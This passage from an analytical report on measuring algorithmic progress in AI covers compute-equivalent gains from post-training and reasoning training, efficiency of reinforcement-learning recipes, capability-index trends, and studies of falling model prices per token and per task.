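| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on detailed answers from a larger one | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

In a summary of the work, Davidson and colleagues give a typical gain of 5 to 30 times on relevant benchmarks. The one-off compute needed was below 10% of that used for pre-training in every case, and often below 0.1%. Most of the enhancements didn't make the model more expensive to run, but a few multiplied the cost of an answer by around 100. These figures leave out labour. One project needed people to judge 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning, which would take more than 1,100 hours even at five seconds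 a step.

The team used existing results rather than running its own experiments. It looked for small models with an enhancement that had beaten larger models without it. Toolformer, for example, took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train and beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³, on several tests. On those tests, the enhancement was therefore worth at least a 20-fold increase in training compute.

The size of such a lower bound depends on which models existed. Few-shot prompting (putting solved examples in the prompt) has a gain of "over 26" on one benchmark, the same figure as for rating 100 candidate answers. In both cases, a version of GPT-3 with 6 or 7 billion parameters beat the version with 175 billion, and no larger version existed to compare it with.

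Where the team found no suitable pair, it estimated the gain by assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In one study, feedback on each step of a solution instead of just the final answer raised a maths score by 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times the pre-training compute had scored 20 points higher. Under that assumption, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

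Estimates made this way can depend heavily on the models and tests used. The gain of 9 from chain-of-thought prompting comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. It performed worse than a model with that much compute should, which made the smaller model with the better prompt look better by comparison. Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with Anthropic models and got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven tests. An eighth test gave no meaningful result because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The new tests also involved less mathematics, which probably explains part of the drop.

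The method gives unreliable estimates when extra compute barely improves the base model. Google fine-tuned PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific papers, then had it answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. On a set of hard maths problems, the calculation equates this combination to using 1.2 million times as much compute, which is not believable. On easier word problems, the same combination is equivalent to using 6 times as much.

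Researchers who invent a technique also tend to test it where it works well. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, and the gain was over 3,900-fold when people rated how well it did so, but there was no gain on many standard language tests. The range of 5 to 30 is a reasonable guide to how much an enhancement helps with the right kind of task, but a poor guide to how much a model improves overall.

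### Reasoning training in GPT and Claude models

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied the same design to reasoning models in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. The first of these models, OpenAI's o1, had come out the year before. It probably started as GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, and then went through reinforcement learning that improved its chains of thought. Ho and Berg think this added less than 20% to the training compute, so nearly all of the difference in scores must come from something other than extra training compute.

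One before-and-after comparison starts with the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. A sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) fitted to this data gives the score to expect from an ordinary GPT model at any amount of pre-training compute. The estimated gain is the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, divided by GPT-4o's compute.

The estimated gain depends heavily on the slope of the curve. Suppose an ordinary model scores 50%, and the curve predicts 65% with ten times the compute. A reasoning model that scores 65% then has a gain of 10, and one that scores 78% has a gain of about 110. If the curve were slightly steeper and predicted 70% instead of 65%, the gain for the model that scores 78% would fall to 31.

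On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, o1 gained roughly 9 over GPT-4o. Ho and Berg also used MATH level 5 (high-school competition problems) and OTIS Mock AIME (harder practice problems for a mathematics contest). They made the same comparison for o1-preview, an early version of o1, and for o3, o1's successor. The o3 result is the most speculative because OpenAI may have built o3 on the newer GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.

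One more usable pair came from Anthropic, which released the final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The comparison assumes that 3.7 is simply 3.5 with reasoning training. Anthropic encouraged that reading by calling 3.7, with its "extended thinking" switched off, an upgraded version of 3.5. Other developers' models didn't qualify, either because the developer had too few to fit a curve or because nobody had good estimates of their training compute.

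For both companies' models, the gains fell between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Ho and Berg describe this as plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer. The central estimate is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for the Transformer, but far below the MIT group's extrapolation to the scale of 2023 models. Which advance was bigger therefore depends on the scale at which they are compared.

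The central estimate could be too low or too high. OpenAI's larger GPT models also had better algorithms than its smaller ones, so the fitted curve overstates the effect of extra compute and therefore understates the gain from reasoning training. But if Anthropic or OpenAI made other improvements between the two models in a pair, the estimated gain from reasoning training includes those too.

The gain also varies between benchmarks. With its longest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on OTIS Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg then checked every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection for which they had a suitable pair of models. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning helped little with creative writing or with guessing a photograph's location. Mathematics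 benefits more, perhaps because a computer can check the answers, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal. Most benchmarks consist of questions with checkable answers, so they probably overstate how much reasoning training helps with ordinary work.

### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

Reasoning models do better partly because they write much more before they answer. Ho and Berg separated this effect from that of training by using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. They measured the gain from training by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.7 without extended thinking, then divided the total gain by that figure to get the gain from longer thinking. The two gains were roughly equal, so a tenfold total gain would be a gain of about 3.2 times from training multiplied by about 3.2 times from longer thinking.

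However, even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 did. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Part of the gain Ho and Berg attributed to training was therefore also an effect of longer answers.

The philosopher Toby Ord used the same data to correct for the difference in output length. He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different output lengths and used it to estimate the model's score with only as many tokens as 3.5 had used. The gap between that estimate and 3.5's actual score is the gain from training when output length is held equal. The rest of the improvement comes from longer outputs.

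| Benchmark | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord concludes that most of the benefit of reasoning training has come from spending more compute on each answer, which is a recurring cost.

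Ord's shares are in percentage points and Ho and Berg's are in equivalent compute, so the two splits aren't directly comparable. The correction for length is sound, but the label "longer answers" understates the role of training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make good use of chains of thought up to 30 times as long because Anthropic had trained it to. Nobody in this exchange tested what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do with the same number of tokens, for example by answering each question 30 times and taking the most common answer. Without that test, it's unclear how much of the second column a model without that training could have achieved.

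In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepted that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but added that this training also lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of test-time compute. Epoch AI also expected the extra cost to be temporary, because the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

Epoch AI disagrees more strongly with Ord's estimate of what further reinforcement learning can achieve. Ord based it on two charts OpenAI published with o1. In one, 100 times more test-time compute raises the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning raises it from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep, so matching the gain from test-time compute would take 100 × 100, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies that OpenAI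 had removed the numbers from the compute axes, that there are few data points, and that better algorithms have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since then.

A forecaster who uses Ho and Berg's result therefore has to decide whether to count test-time compute. If it isn't counted, the gain from reasoning training was about 10. If the comparison has to hold answer length constant, the gain was at most about 3, and Ord's correction suggests it was smaller.

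### Efficiency gains within reinforcement learning

Experiments support Epoch AI's point that the algorithm matters. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues at Meta and several universities spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of maths problems. They described each recipe with this curve:

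R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of new problems that the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved beforehand. A is the ceiling that R approaches as C increases. C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway from R₀ to A, and B measures how steeply R rises.

Some changes to a recipe raised the ceiling. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about 2 points. Other changes mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some recipes that looked better with little compute fell behind with more, so small tests can lead researchers to choose the wrong recipe.

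Different ceilings also affect the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose two recipes start from a score of 20% and have the ceilings of 52% and 61% from the precision experiment. To keep the example simple, suppose also that B is 2 for both and that C_mid is the same. The advantage of the better recipe then depends on the score someone wants to reach:

| Target score | How much more compute the weaker recipe needs |
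|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2.3 times |
| 51% | 3.2 times |
| 55% | No amount is enough |

The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. According to Epoch AI, ScaleRL's scores on a similar benchmark rose with compute more than twice as steeply as those of GRPO, the method the Chinese company DeepSeek used. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one long run closely predicted the results at 100,000.

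Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours rather than arithmetic operations. One of their largest efficiency gains came from reducing the time chips spent waiting for other parts of the system. This saves money but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it isn't algorithmic progress in the usual sense.

The results also show that the gains from pre-training and post-training are hard to separate. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Better pre-training may therefore reduce the compute that post-training needs, even when the post-training recipe stays the same.

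Newer work suggests that results from mathematics may not carry over to other subjects. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained an Alibaba Qwen model and a Google Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The team also fitted scaling curves and found that the curves' reliability depended on the training data and the subject of the test.

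Cheng and colleagues found that the benefit of reinforcement learning can depend on how many attempts a model gets. On most of their maths tests, training raised the share of problems that the model solved at the first attempt but lowered the share that it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The compute-equivalent gain would then be above 1 for someone who uses only the first answer and below 1 for someone who can check a thousand. On BoxNet, however, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised both success rates, from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

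The two sets of experiments show that there was room for large efficiency gains in reinforcement learning after the first reasoning models came out. They don't give a yearly rate of progress, because the recipes weren't chosen to represent successive years.

### Faster growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index

If reasoning training was such a large advance, it should show in the overall trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examined the 17 models that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between December 2021 and December 2025. Two straight lines fitted these records better than one. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before the break between the lines and by 15.5 afterwards, a speed-up of 1.85 times (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1).

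The index rises with the logarithm of compute, so if better methods contributed twice as many points a year as before, the yearly compute factor would be squared, for example from 3 to 9. But some of the points come from growth in training compute and from longer answers, so the total gain in points can't be converted into a rate of algorithmic progress without knowing how much each contributed.

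The timing doesn't fit reasoning models especially well. The best estimate for the break is 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it also ends before that release.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the link more directly by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. For three measures (the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score), separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a speed-up.

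In the most recent version, with data from September 2026, scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. The line for reasoning models starts in September 2024, almost 5 points above the line for other models. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, very close to the reasoning line.

The figure of 6 points a year understates how fast ordinary models were improving when reasoning models arrived. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next ordinary model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. That long pause lowers the slope. From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best ordinary model gained 11 points in a year, which is much closer to the 14 for reasoning models. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, but the pattern is consistent with a break in the trend in the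 spring of 2024. Progress among ordinary models seems to have sped up, starting before the first reasoning model.

Post-training may still have been the cause. Developers were using more reinforcement learning at about this time, and some models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning may have benefited from it. But developers were also letting models write longer answers. In addition, Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models largely means comparing later models with earlier ones. Anything else that improved after early 2025 will look like an effect of reasoning.

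The three measures that sped up also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. The index is good evidence that progress on such tasks sped up, but much weaker evidence of how much of the change came from post-training.

### Why a one-off gain is not a yearly rate

The tenfold gain from reasoning can't be combined with the pre-training estimate of 3 times a year to give algorithmic progress of 30 times a year, because the tenfold gain has no natural time period. GPT-4o and o1 came out seven months apart, and a tenfold gain over seven months is equivalent to about 50-fold a year. The two Claude models came out four months apart, and the same gain over that period would be more than 800-fold a year. Spread over the two years from GPT-4o's release to mid-2026, it would be 3.2-fold a year.

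A yearly rate for post-training has to be calculated from how its gain changes over time. Suppose the best post-training was worth a factor of 10 over the base model in 2024 and a factor of 15 in 2025. Post-training then improved by a factor of 1.5 in that year. If pre-training efficiency also improved threefold and the two effects multiplied, the total improvement would be 4.5 times, far below the 30 times obtained by multiplying 3 by the full gain of 10. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues suggested tracking the gain this way. The only yearly estimate for post-training alone still seems to be an informal figure from Anthropic.

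Multiplying gains from different benchmarks is also a mistake. If reasoning training gives a 9-fold gain on science questions and a 30-fold gain on mathematics, those are two measurements of one improvement, and their product of 270 is meaningless. Nor should gains be multiplied across enhancements that help with different tasks. A 20-fold gain on arithmetic from a calculator and a 13-fold gain on factual questions from a web browser don't imply a 260-fold gain on any task.

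Even on one benchmark, enhancements often overlap. A model that has learned to write out its reasoning gains little from a prompt that asks it to do so. DeepMind added six techniques one after another to AlphaCode, a programming system. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but three of the techniques slightly lowered it. Davidson and colleagues expected the combined gain from several enhancements to be smaller than the product of their separate gains, but few papers had reported both.

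The baselines also differ. The 2023 survey mostly measured enhancements against fairly raw models, whereas GPT-4o had already had considerable post-training before OpenAI turned it into a reasoning model. The gain of 10 for reasoning therefore adds to some of the gains in the survey and replaces others, such as the one from chain-of-thought prompts.

### The missing data on post-training compute

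To measure a trend in post-training efficiency, researchers would need to know how much compute developers use for post-training, which most developers don't publish. Outside estimates are rough. In the notes behind its data, Epoch AI assumed that the additional post-training for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, took between 1% and 100% as much compute as training the model it started from. For xAI's Grok 4, it assumed that reinforcement learning took between 10% and 100% as much compute as pre-training.

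This uncertainty is tolerable in estimates of total training compute. Kimi K2 Thinking's total is between 3 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a factor of 2. But its post-training compute is uncertain by a factor of 100, which is larger than most of the efficiency gains the figure would be used to measure.

DeepSeek has disclosed more than most developers. From its figures, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 22% as much, for everything afterwards. This ratio can change quickly. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out only months apart.

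A usable record would list the compute for each stage of post-training separately, including the compute used to generate the model's practice answers and to train any teacher model. It would also give the base model's scores and the number of tokens that the base and post-trained models each generated during the tests. Companies have all of this information for their own models.

Outside researchers could partly isolate post-training gains by taking one openly available base model, applying the best published post-training recipe from each year since 2022, and giving every version the same number of tokens per answer. If they ran each recipe with several amounts of compute, they could measure how much less post-training compute it takes each year to reach the same score. The data experiment described on Dwarkesh Patel's website did much the same for pre-training.

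## Falling prices for running models at a fixed level of performance

Developers rarely publish how much compute their models use, but they do publish prices, usually in dollars per million tokens, so researchers can track the price of reaching a given benchmark score. Their main estimates are that this price falls by a factor of about 1.7 to 13 a year, though for some scores it has fallen much faster.

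Customers buy finished models, so these figures reflect gains from post-training. They also reflect cheaper chips, better software for running models and changes in profit margins, none of which count as algorithmic progress in the sense used for training.

### Cheaper to train and cheaper to run

Running a trained model is called inference. Inference efficiency is about the compute a model needs each time it does a task, not the compute used to train it. The compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, which are the ones the model uses for that token.

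An advance can improve the efficiency of training a model and of running it by different amounts. When developers choose the best model size for their training budget, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of training compute. If better methods cut the training compute needed for a given ability to a third, the model can be smaller by a factor of √3, so the compute needed to run it falls by a factor of only about 1.7 per token.

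Developers can also trade training efficiency for inference efficiency, or the reverse. They often "overtrain" a small model on more text than is optimal, which wastes training compute but makes the model cheap to run. Reasoning training has the opposite effect when longer answers substitute for some pre-training, because this saves training compute but makes the model more expensive to run. Some techniques affect only inference. In speculative sampling, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once.

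In a post on LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, the MIT group that ran the LSTM experiments, treat the price of a token as the number of active parameters multiplied by the cost per parameter. Distillation, mixture-of-experts and overtraining reduce the number of active parameters needed for a given score. Speculative sampling and better use of memory reduce the cost per parameter.

### Price per token and price per task

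The price of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

The price per token and the price per task can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the total cost. Token use had fallen almost ninefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

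A model with a low price per token can also be expensive per task. *MALBO* (2025) cites Alibaba's Qwen-3, which cost more to run overall than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 despite its lower price per token. The difference between price per token and cost per task matters most for reasoning models. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a median of 94.7% of the spending in reasoning runs went to the model's thinking rather than its answer. Users can often choose how long a model thinks, so the same model's cost per task can vary at a fixed price per token.

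List prices alone also don't account for differences in quality. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the list price per million tokens fell 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is about fourfold a year, but Gemini was a far better model, so the price of GPT-3's level of performance fell faster.

### Early estimates from token prices

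The first studies to hold quality fixed tracked the lowest token price at which any model reached a given score. In 2024, the investment firm a16z used MMLU scores and estimated that this price fell about tenfold a year. In March 2025, Epoch AI applied the same method to six benchmarks and found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year.

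The fastest price declines were measured over short periods. When GPT-4o came out in May 2024, it scored 53% on GPQA Diamond and cost $7.50 per million tokens. Seven months later, Microsoft's Phi 4 matched that score at $0.12 per million tokens. A line fitted to the only four models that set the trend over those months falls by almost 900-fold a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

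Epoch AI has since also criticised this study for not accounting for the longer answers of reasoning models, and for being unusually vulnerable to leaked test questions and to developers training their models for the tests. Small, cheap models may gain the most from such leaks and training, because distillation tends to help more on benchmarks than on other tasks.

### Removing competition and hardware

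The MIT group tried to solve the first problem and then to work out how much of the fall in prices came from better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first posted in November 2025 and revised in March 2026) estimated the cost of running whole benchmarks. It used token counts from Epoch AI's tests and historical prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, which tracks models' prices and scores. For each model, it used the lowest price that any provider charged.

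The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. The largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The smallest has 21 prices for 19 models and covers SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. For each benchmark, the team fitted this formula:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, ln(score/(1 − score)), magnifies differences near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain. β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of price at a fixed score. The main analysis drops any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a cost-conscious customer would have no reason to choose it.

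The team then repeated the analysis with only open-weight models. Anyone can download and host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. A fall in their price therefore probably reflects a lower running cost rather than a smaller profit margin. Finally, the team divided the result by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, assuming that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year.

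| Benchmark | Yearly fall, all models | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, hardware gains removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 times (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 times (1.5–6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 times (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 times (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 times (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times (0.7–32.2) | Too little data | Too little data |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first column as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and the last column as algorithmic progress of about 3 times a year.

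On GPQA Diamond, the 5.3-fold fall in price therefore splits into factors of about 1.2 for competition, 1.4 for hardware and 3.2 for everything else. On the AIME problems, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.5 for competition. The true effect of competition on prices shouldn't depend much on which test researchers use, since a model's tokens cost the same on both. The two estimates probably differ because of small samples and real differences between open-weight and proprietary models, such as how good they are at maths.

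The hardware correction is less of a worry. The title of the Epoch AI study that the team cites for it refers to performance per dollar improving by 30% a year. Using that rate would mean dividing by 1.3, which would raise the final figures only to about 3.5 and 3.6.

The choice of models matters much more. When every open-weight model is included, even those that were worse and more expensive than earlier ones, the hardware-adjusted figure drops to 1.9 for the AIME problems and 0.85 for GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond figure would mean that running a model at a fixed score became slightly less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers often build models for speed or for abilities the benchmarks don't test. That is reasonable, but it means the estimate of 3 times a year applies to the most cost-efficient open-weight models, not the typical one.

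Their LessWrong post had handled hardware differently, comparing the current prices of old and new models so that all of them ran on current chips. The cheapest open-weight models at a given MMLU-Pro score became about 12 times cheaper per token each year, while a regression on a wider range of models gave a rate of 3 to 4 times. As with training compute, tracking only the record-setting models gives a much faster rate than tracking the whole field.

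By the square-root relationship, a threefold gain in training efficiency would make each token only 1.7 times cheaper, so the figure of 3 does not confirm Ho and colleagues' estimate for pre-training. The rest of the fall in price would have to come from post-training, distillation, overtraining, mixture-of-experts and serving software. *The Price of Progress* counts all of these as "algorithmic progress", including methods that make better use of chips without reducing the number of operations.

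### Spending more to score higher

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores rise when the cost of running the benchmark stays the same. On GPQA Diamond, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year in their main sample, and by 0.68 once they controlled for cost. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. About half of the measured progress was therefore associated with higher spending on inference.

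The same adjustment removed only about 15% of the progress on the AIME problems and 19% on SWE-bench Verified. The team suggests that reinforcement learning may have helped more on those two tests without directly raising the cost of running a model. Even for GPQA Diamond, the result depends on which models are included. Controlling for cost made no difference among the seven that the paper classes as frontier models, though seven is too few for a firm conclusion.

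The result is an association, so some of the measured effect of spending may come from other differences between the models, such as better training data in the more expensive ones. It is still a reason for caution about benchmark records, because many come from models that cost more to run than their predecessors. While the price of matching an old score fell, the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

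### Epoch AI's estimate of 13 times a year

Epoch AI studied the question again in September 2026, using prices per task. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost after a year is 0.53⁴, or about 8%, of the original, a 13-fold fall.

The study covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score, it finds the cheapest combination of model and thinking time that reaches it at each date. This might be an expensive model that thinks briefly or a cheap one that thinks for a long time. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that prices fell by a factor of 16 to 19 per year for mathematics and 7 to 10 per year for games.

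Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score:

| Time since a model first reached the score | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 66% | 75 times |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7 times |

In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. The price fell about 80-fold a year, six times the average rate, and the comparison starts when prices fall fastest.

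Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors match it. Prices may also fall quickly at first because the first model to reach a score is often large, and developers can then distil it into much smaller ones. Both explanations imply that the early rate won't continue at any given score. For an ability that has been on the market for two years, a forecaster should assume something closer to a 4.7-fold fall per year.

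The figure of 13 is higher than most of the MIT group's estimates, but their interval for the AIME problems includes it. The Epoch AI study starts a year earlier, allows more ways of reaching each score, and does not separate out the effects of hardware or competition. Applying the MIT group's hardware correction would lower 13 to about 9, which would still include the effect of profit margins.

### A price index for the whole market

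Economists who measure inflation usually want to know how prices have changed across a market, not just at its cheapest point. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built such an index for AI models sold to software developers. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale made from 4,605 benchmark scores, and it fits this formula in overlapping 13-month periods:

log(price per token) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

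β measures how much more customers pay for a more capable model, and the changes in δ from month to month are the change in price at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by 0.51 log points a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89). The price of a token from an equally capable model therefore fell about 1.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.1 to 2.4.

The first version of the paper, from August 2026, estimated that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold. That version included August prices, which came from a different source than the prices for earlier months. The fall recorded in August mostly reflected the change of source, since the median price change was zero for models priced in both July and August.

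The index fell because new models offered more capability at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Almost none of the decline came from companies cutting the prices of existing models, which fell by only 7% a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. Two months with important releases, February and September 2025, account for half of the fall, and there was no clear fall from January to July 2026.

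### Contaminated benchmarks

Zhu also tested how much the index depends on doubtful benchmark scores. Ten benchmarks link older and newer models on the capability scale. Zhu could check nine of them for signs that they worked differently for models released in different years, as they would if newer models had seen the questions in training. Six showed such signs, although these could have causes other than exposure in training.

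Removing the six barely changed the ranking of the models (correlation 0.998), but it slowed the measured fall in prices. How much it slowed depends on how the analysis treats uncertainty in the capability scores.

| Treatment of uncertain capability scores | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Draws many plausible scores for each model (chosen in advance) | 1.7 times a year (1.1–2.4) | 1.4 (0.8–2.2) |
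| Pulls uncertain scores towards the average | 2.1 (1.5–2.9) | 1.4 (1.0–2.0) |
| Uses the best estimate as if it were exact | 2.4 (1.8–3.3) | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) |

The rate can change even if the ranking of models stays the same, because the index depends on the distances between models. Suppose one model costs twice as much as a weaker one. If the scale puts them one unit apart, a unit of capability is worth a doubling in price. If the scale puts them two units apart, each unit is worth only a factor of 1.4, so a new model that is one unit better at the same price counts as a smaller saving. In the second and third rows, removing the doubtful benchmarks cut the estimated value of a unit of capability by about half.

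The same problem affects any estimate that converts a capability scale into a rate, including those that convert index points into training compute. Two scales can rank models almost identically and still give very different rates of progress.

Zhu's first version also gave a result for the price per completed task, but the revised paper withdraws it because the data don't establish it. The token counts were measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. All the intervals include both a fall and a rise. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that offered the cheapest way to reach some score in Epoch AI's study, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold rate.

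### Why a tenfold fall and a twofold fall can both be right

Suppose ten equally capable models each cost $10 per million tokens. A year later they still cost $10, and a new model with the same ability costs $1. The lowest price has fallen tenfold, but the average on a logarithmic scale, which a regression on log prices uses, has fallen by only a fifth, to about $8.10. Customers save 90% only if they switch to the new model.

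CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* used Artificial Analysis data to track the lowest cost of reaching one level of capability in 2026. That cost fell 56-fold, from $1.22 per task in February to $0.022 in August, while Zhu's index barely moved.

However, the difference between the cheapest option and the average doesn't explain the whole gap. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest token, and it still fell far less than 13-fold a year. It fell 1.6-fold a year among models more capable than the median model of January 2025, and 2.3-fold among those above the 75th percentile.

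Part of the remaining gap probably comes from measuring the price per token instead of the price per task. If a new model solves a problem with a fifth of the tokens at the same price per token, the task becomes five times cheaper, as the FrontierMath example shows. The age of the capability levels also matters. Fourteen models on sale in January 2025 were already above Zhu's median, so that level was past the stage when prices fall fastest.

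Zhu's index also gives every listing equal weight, regardless of use. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a simpler version of the index fell about 7-fold a year unweighted and 22-fold when weighted by usage. The sample is small and comes from a single marketplace, but the difference suggests that customers move towards models that offer better value. If so, the unweighted index understates the savings of people who buy tokens.

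Studies that track the cheapest option are better for estimating what a well-informed developer will pay to automate a task next year. Zhu's index is closer to what a statistical agency would need to adjust a country's inflation figures.

### What a price includes

The price of a task is the number of tokens multiplied by the active parameters per token, the cost of running each parameter, and the seller's markup. For example, a task becomes 12 times cheaper (2 × 3 × 2) if a new model uses half as many tokens and a third as many active parameters per token, each parameter costs half as much to run, and the markup stays the same.

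Post-training could explain much of the fall in prices. Developers can train a model to reason more concisely, as Epoch AI says Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, and they can distil large models into small ones. But better pre-training could also have made a smaller model good enough, and new chips or software could have made models cheaper to run. A customer who sees only the price can't tell which of these happened.

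Prices also depend on the seller's markup. A reader of Epoch AI's summary objected that some of the fall in prices may be a subsidy, because investors are covering large losses at AI companies. If the subsidies have grown, the underlying cost has fallen more slowly than the price. This objection applies less to open-weight models, because the companies that host them compete on price and mostly have no research programme to fund.

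Prices of open-weight models exclude the cost of training, because a host pays for chips and electricity but not for the training run. If a developer spends ten times as much on reinforcement learning and the resulting model is half the price to run, the price data show a twofold gain but not the extra spending. Price studies therefore leave out post-training compute, as the benchmark studies do, and they leave out pre-training compute as well.

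None of these price studies compares open-weight models built on the same base model, which could separate out the effect of post-training. Such models have the same number of active parameters, so each token should cost about the same to produce on the same host. Any difference in the cost of reaching a given score would then come from post-training, through a higher success rate or shorter answers.

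## Company statements and outside attempts to account for the gains

Developers know how much compute each stage of their training takes and which ideas reduced it, but they publish very little of this. Companies occasionally give a round number for their rate of progress. These numbers deserve some weight because the people who give them have seen experiments that outsiders haven't. But they usually come without data or a clear definition, so readers have to infer from context whether they include post-training.

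### Amodei's estimate of 4 times a year

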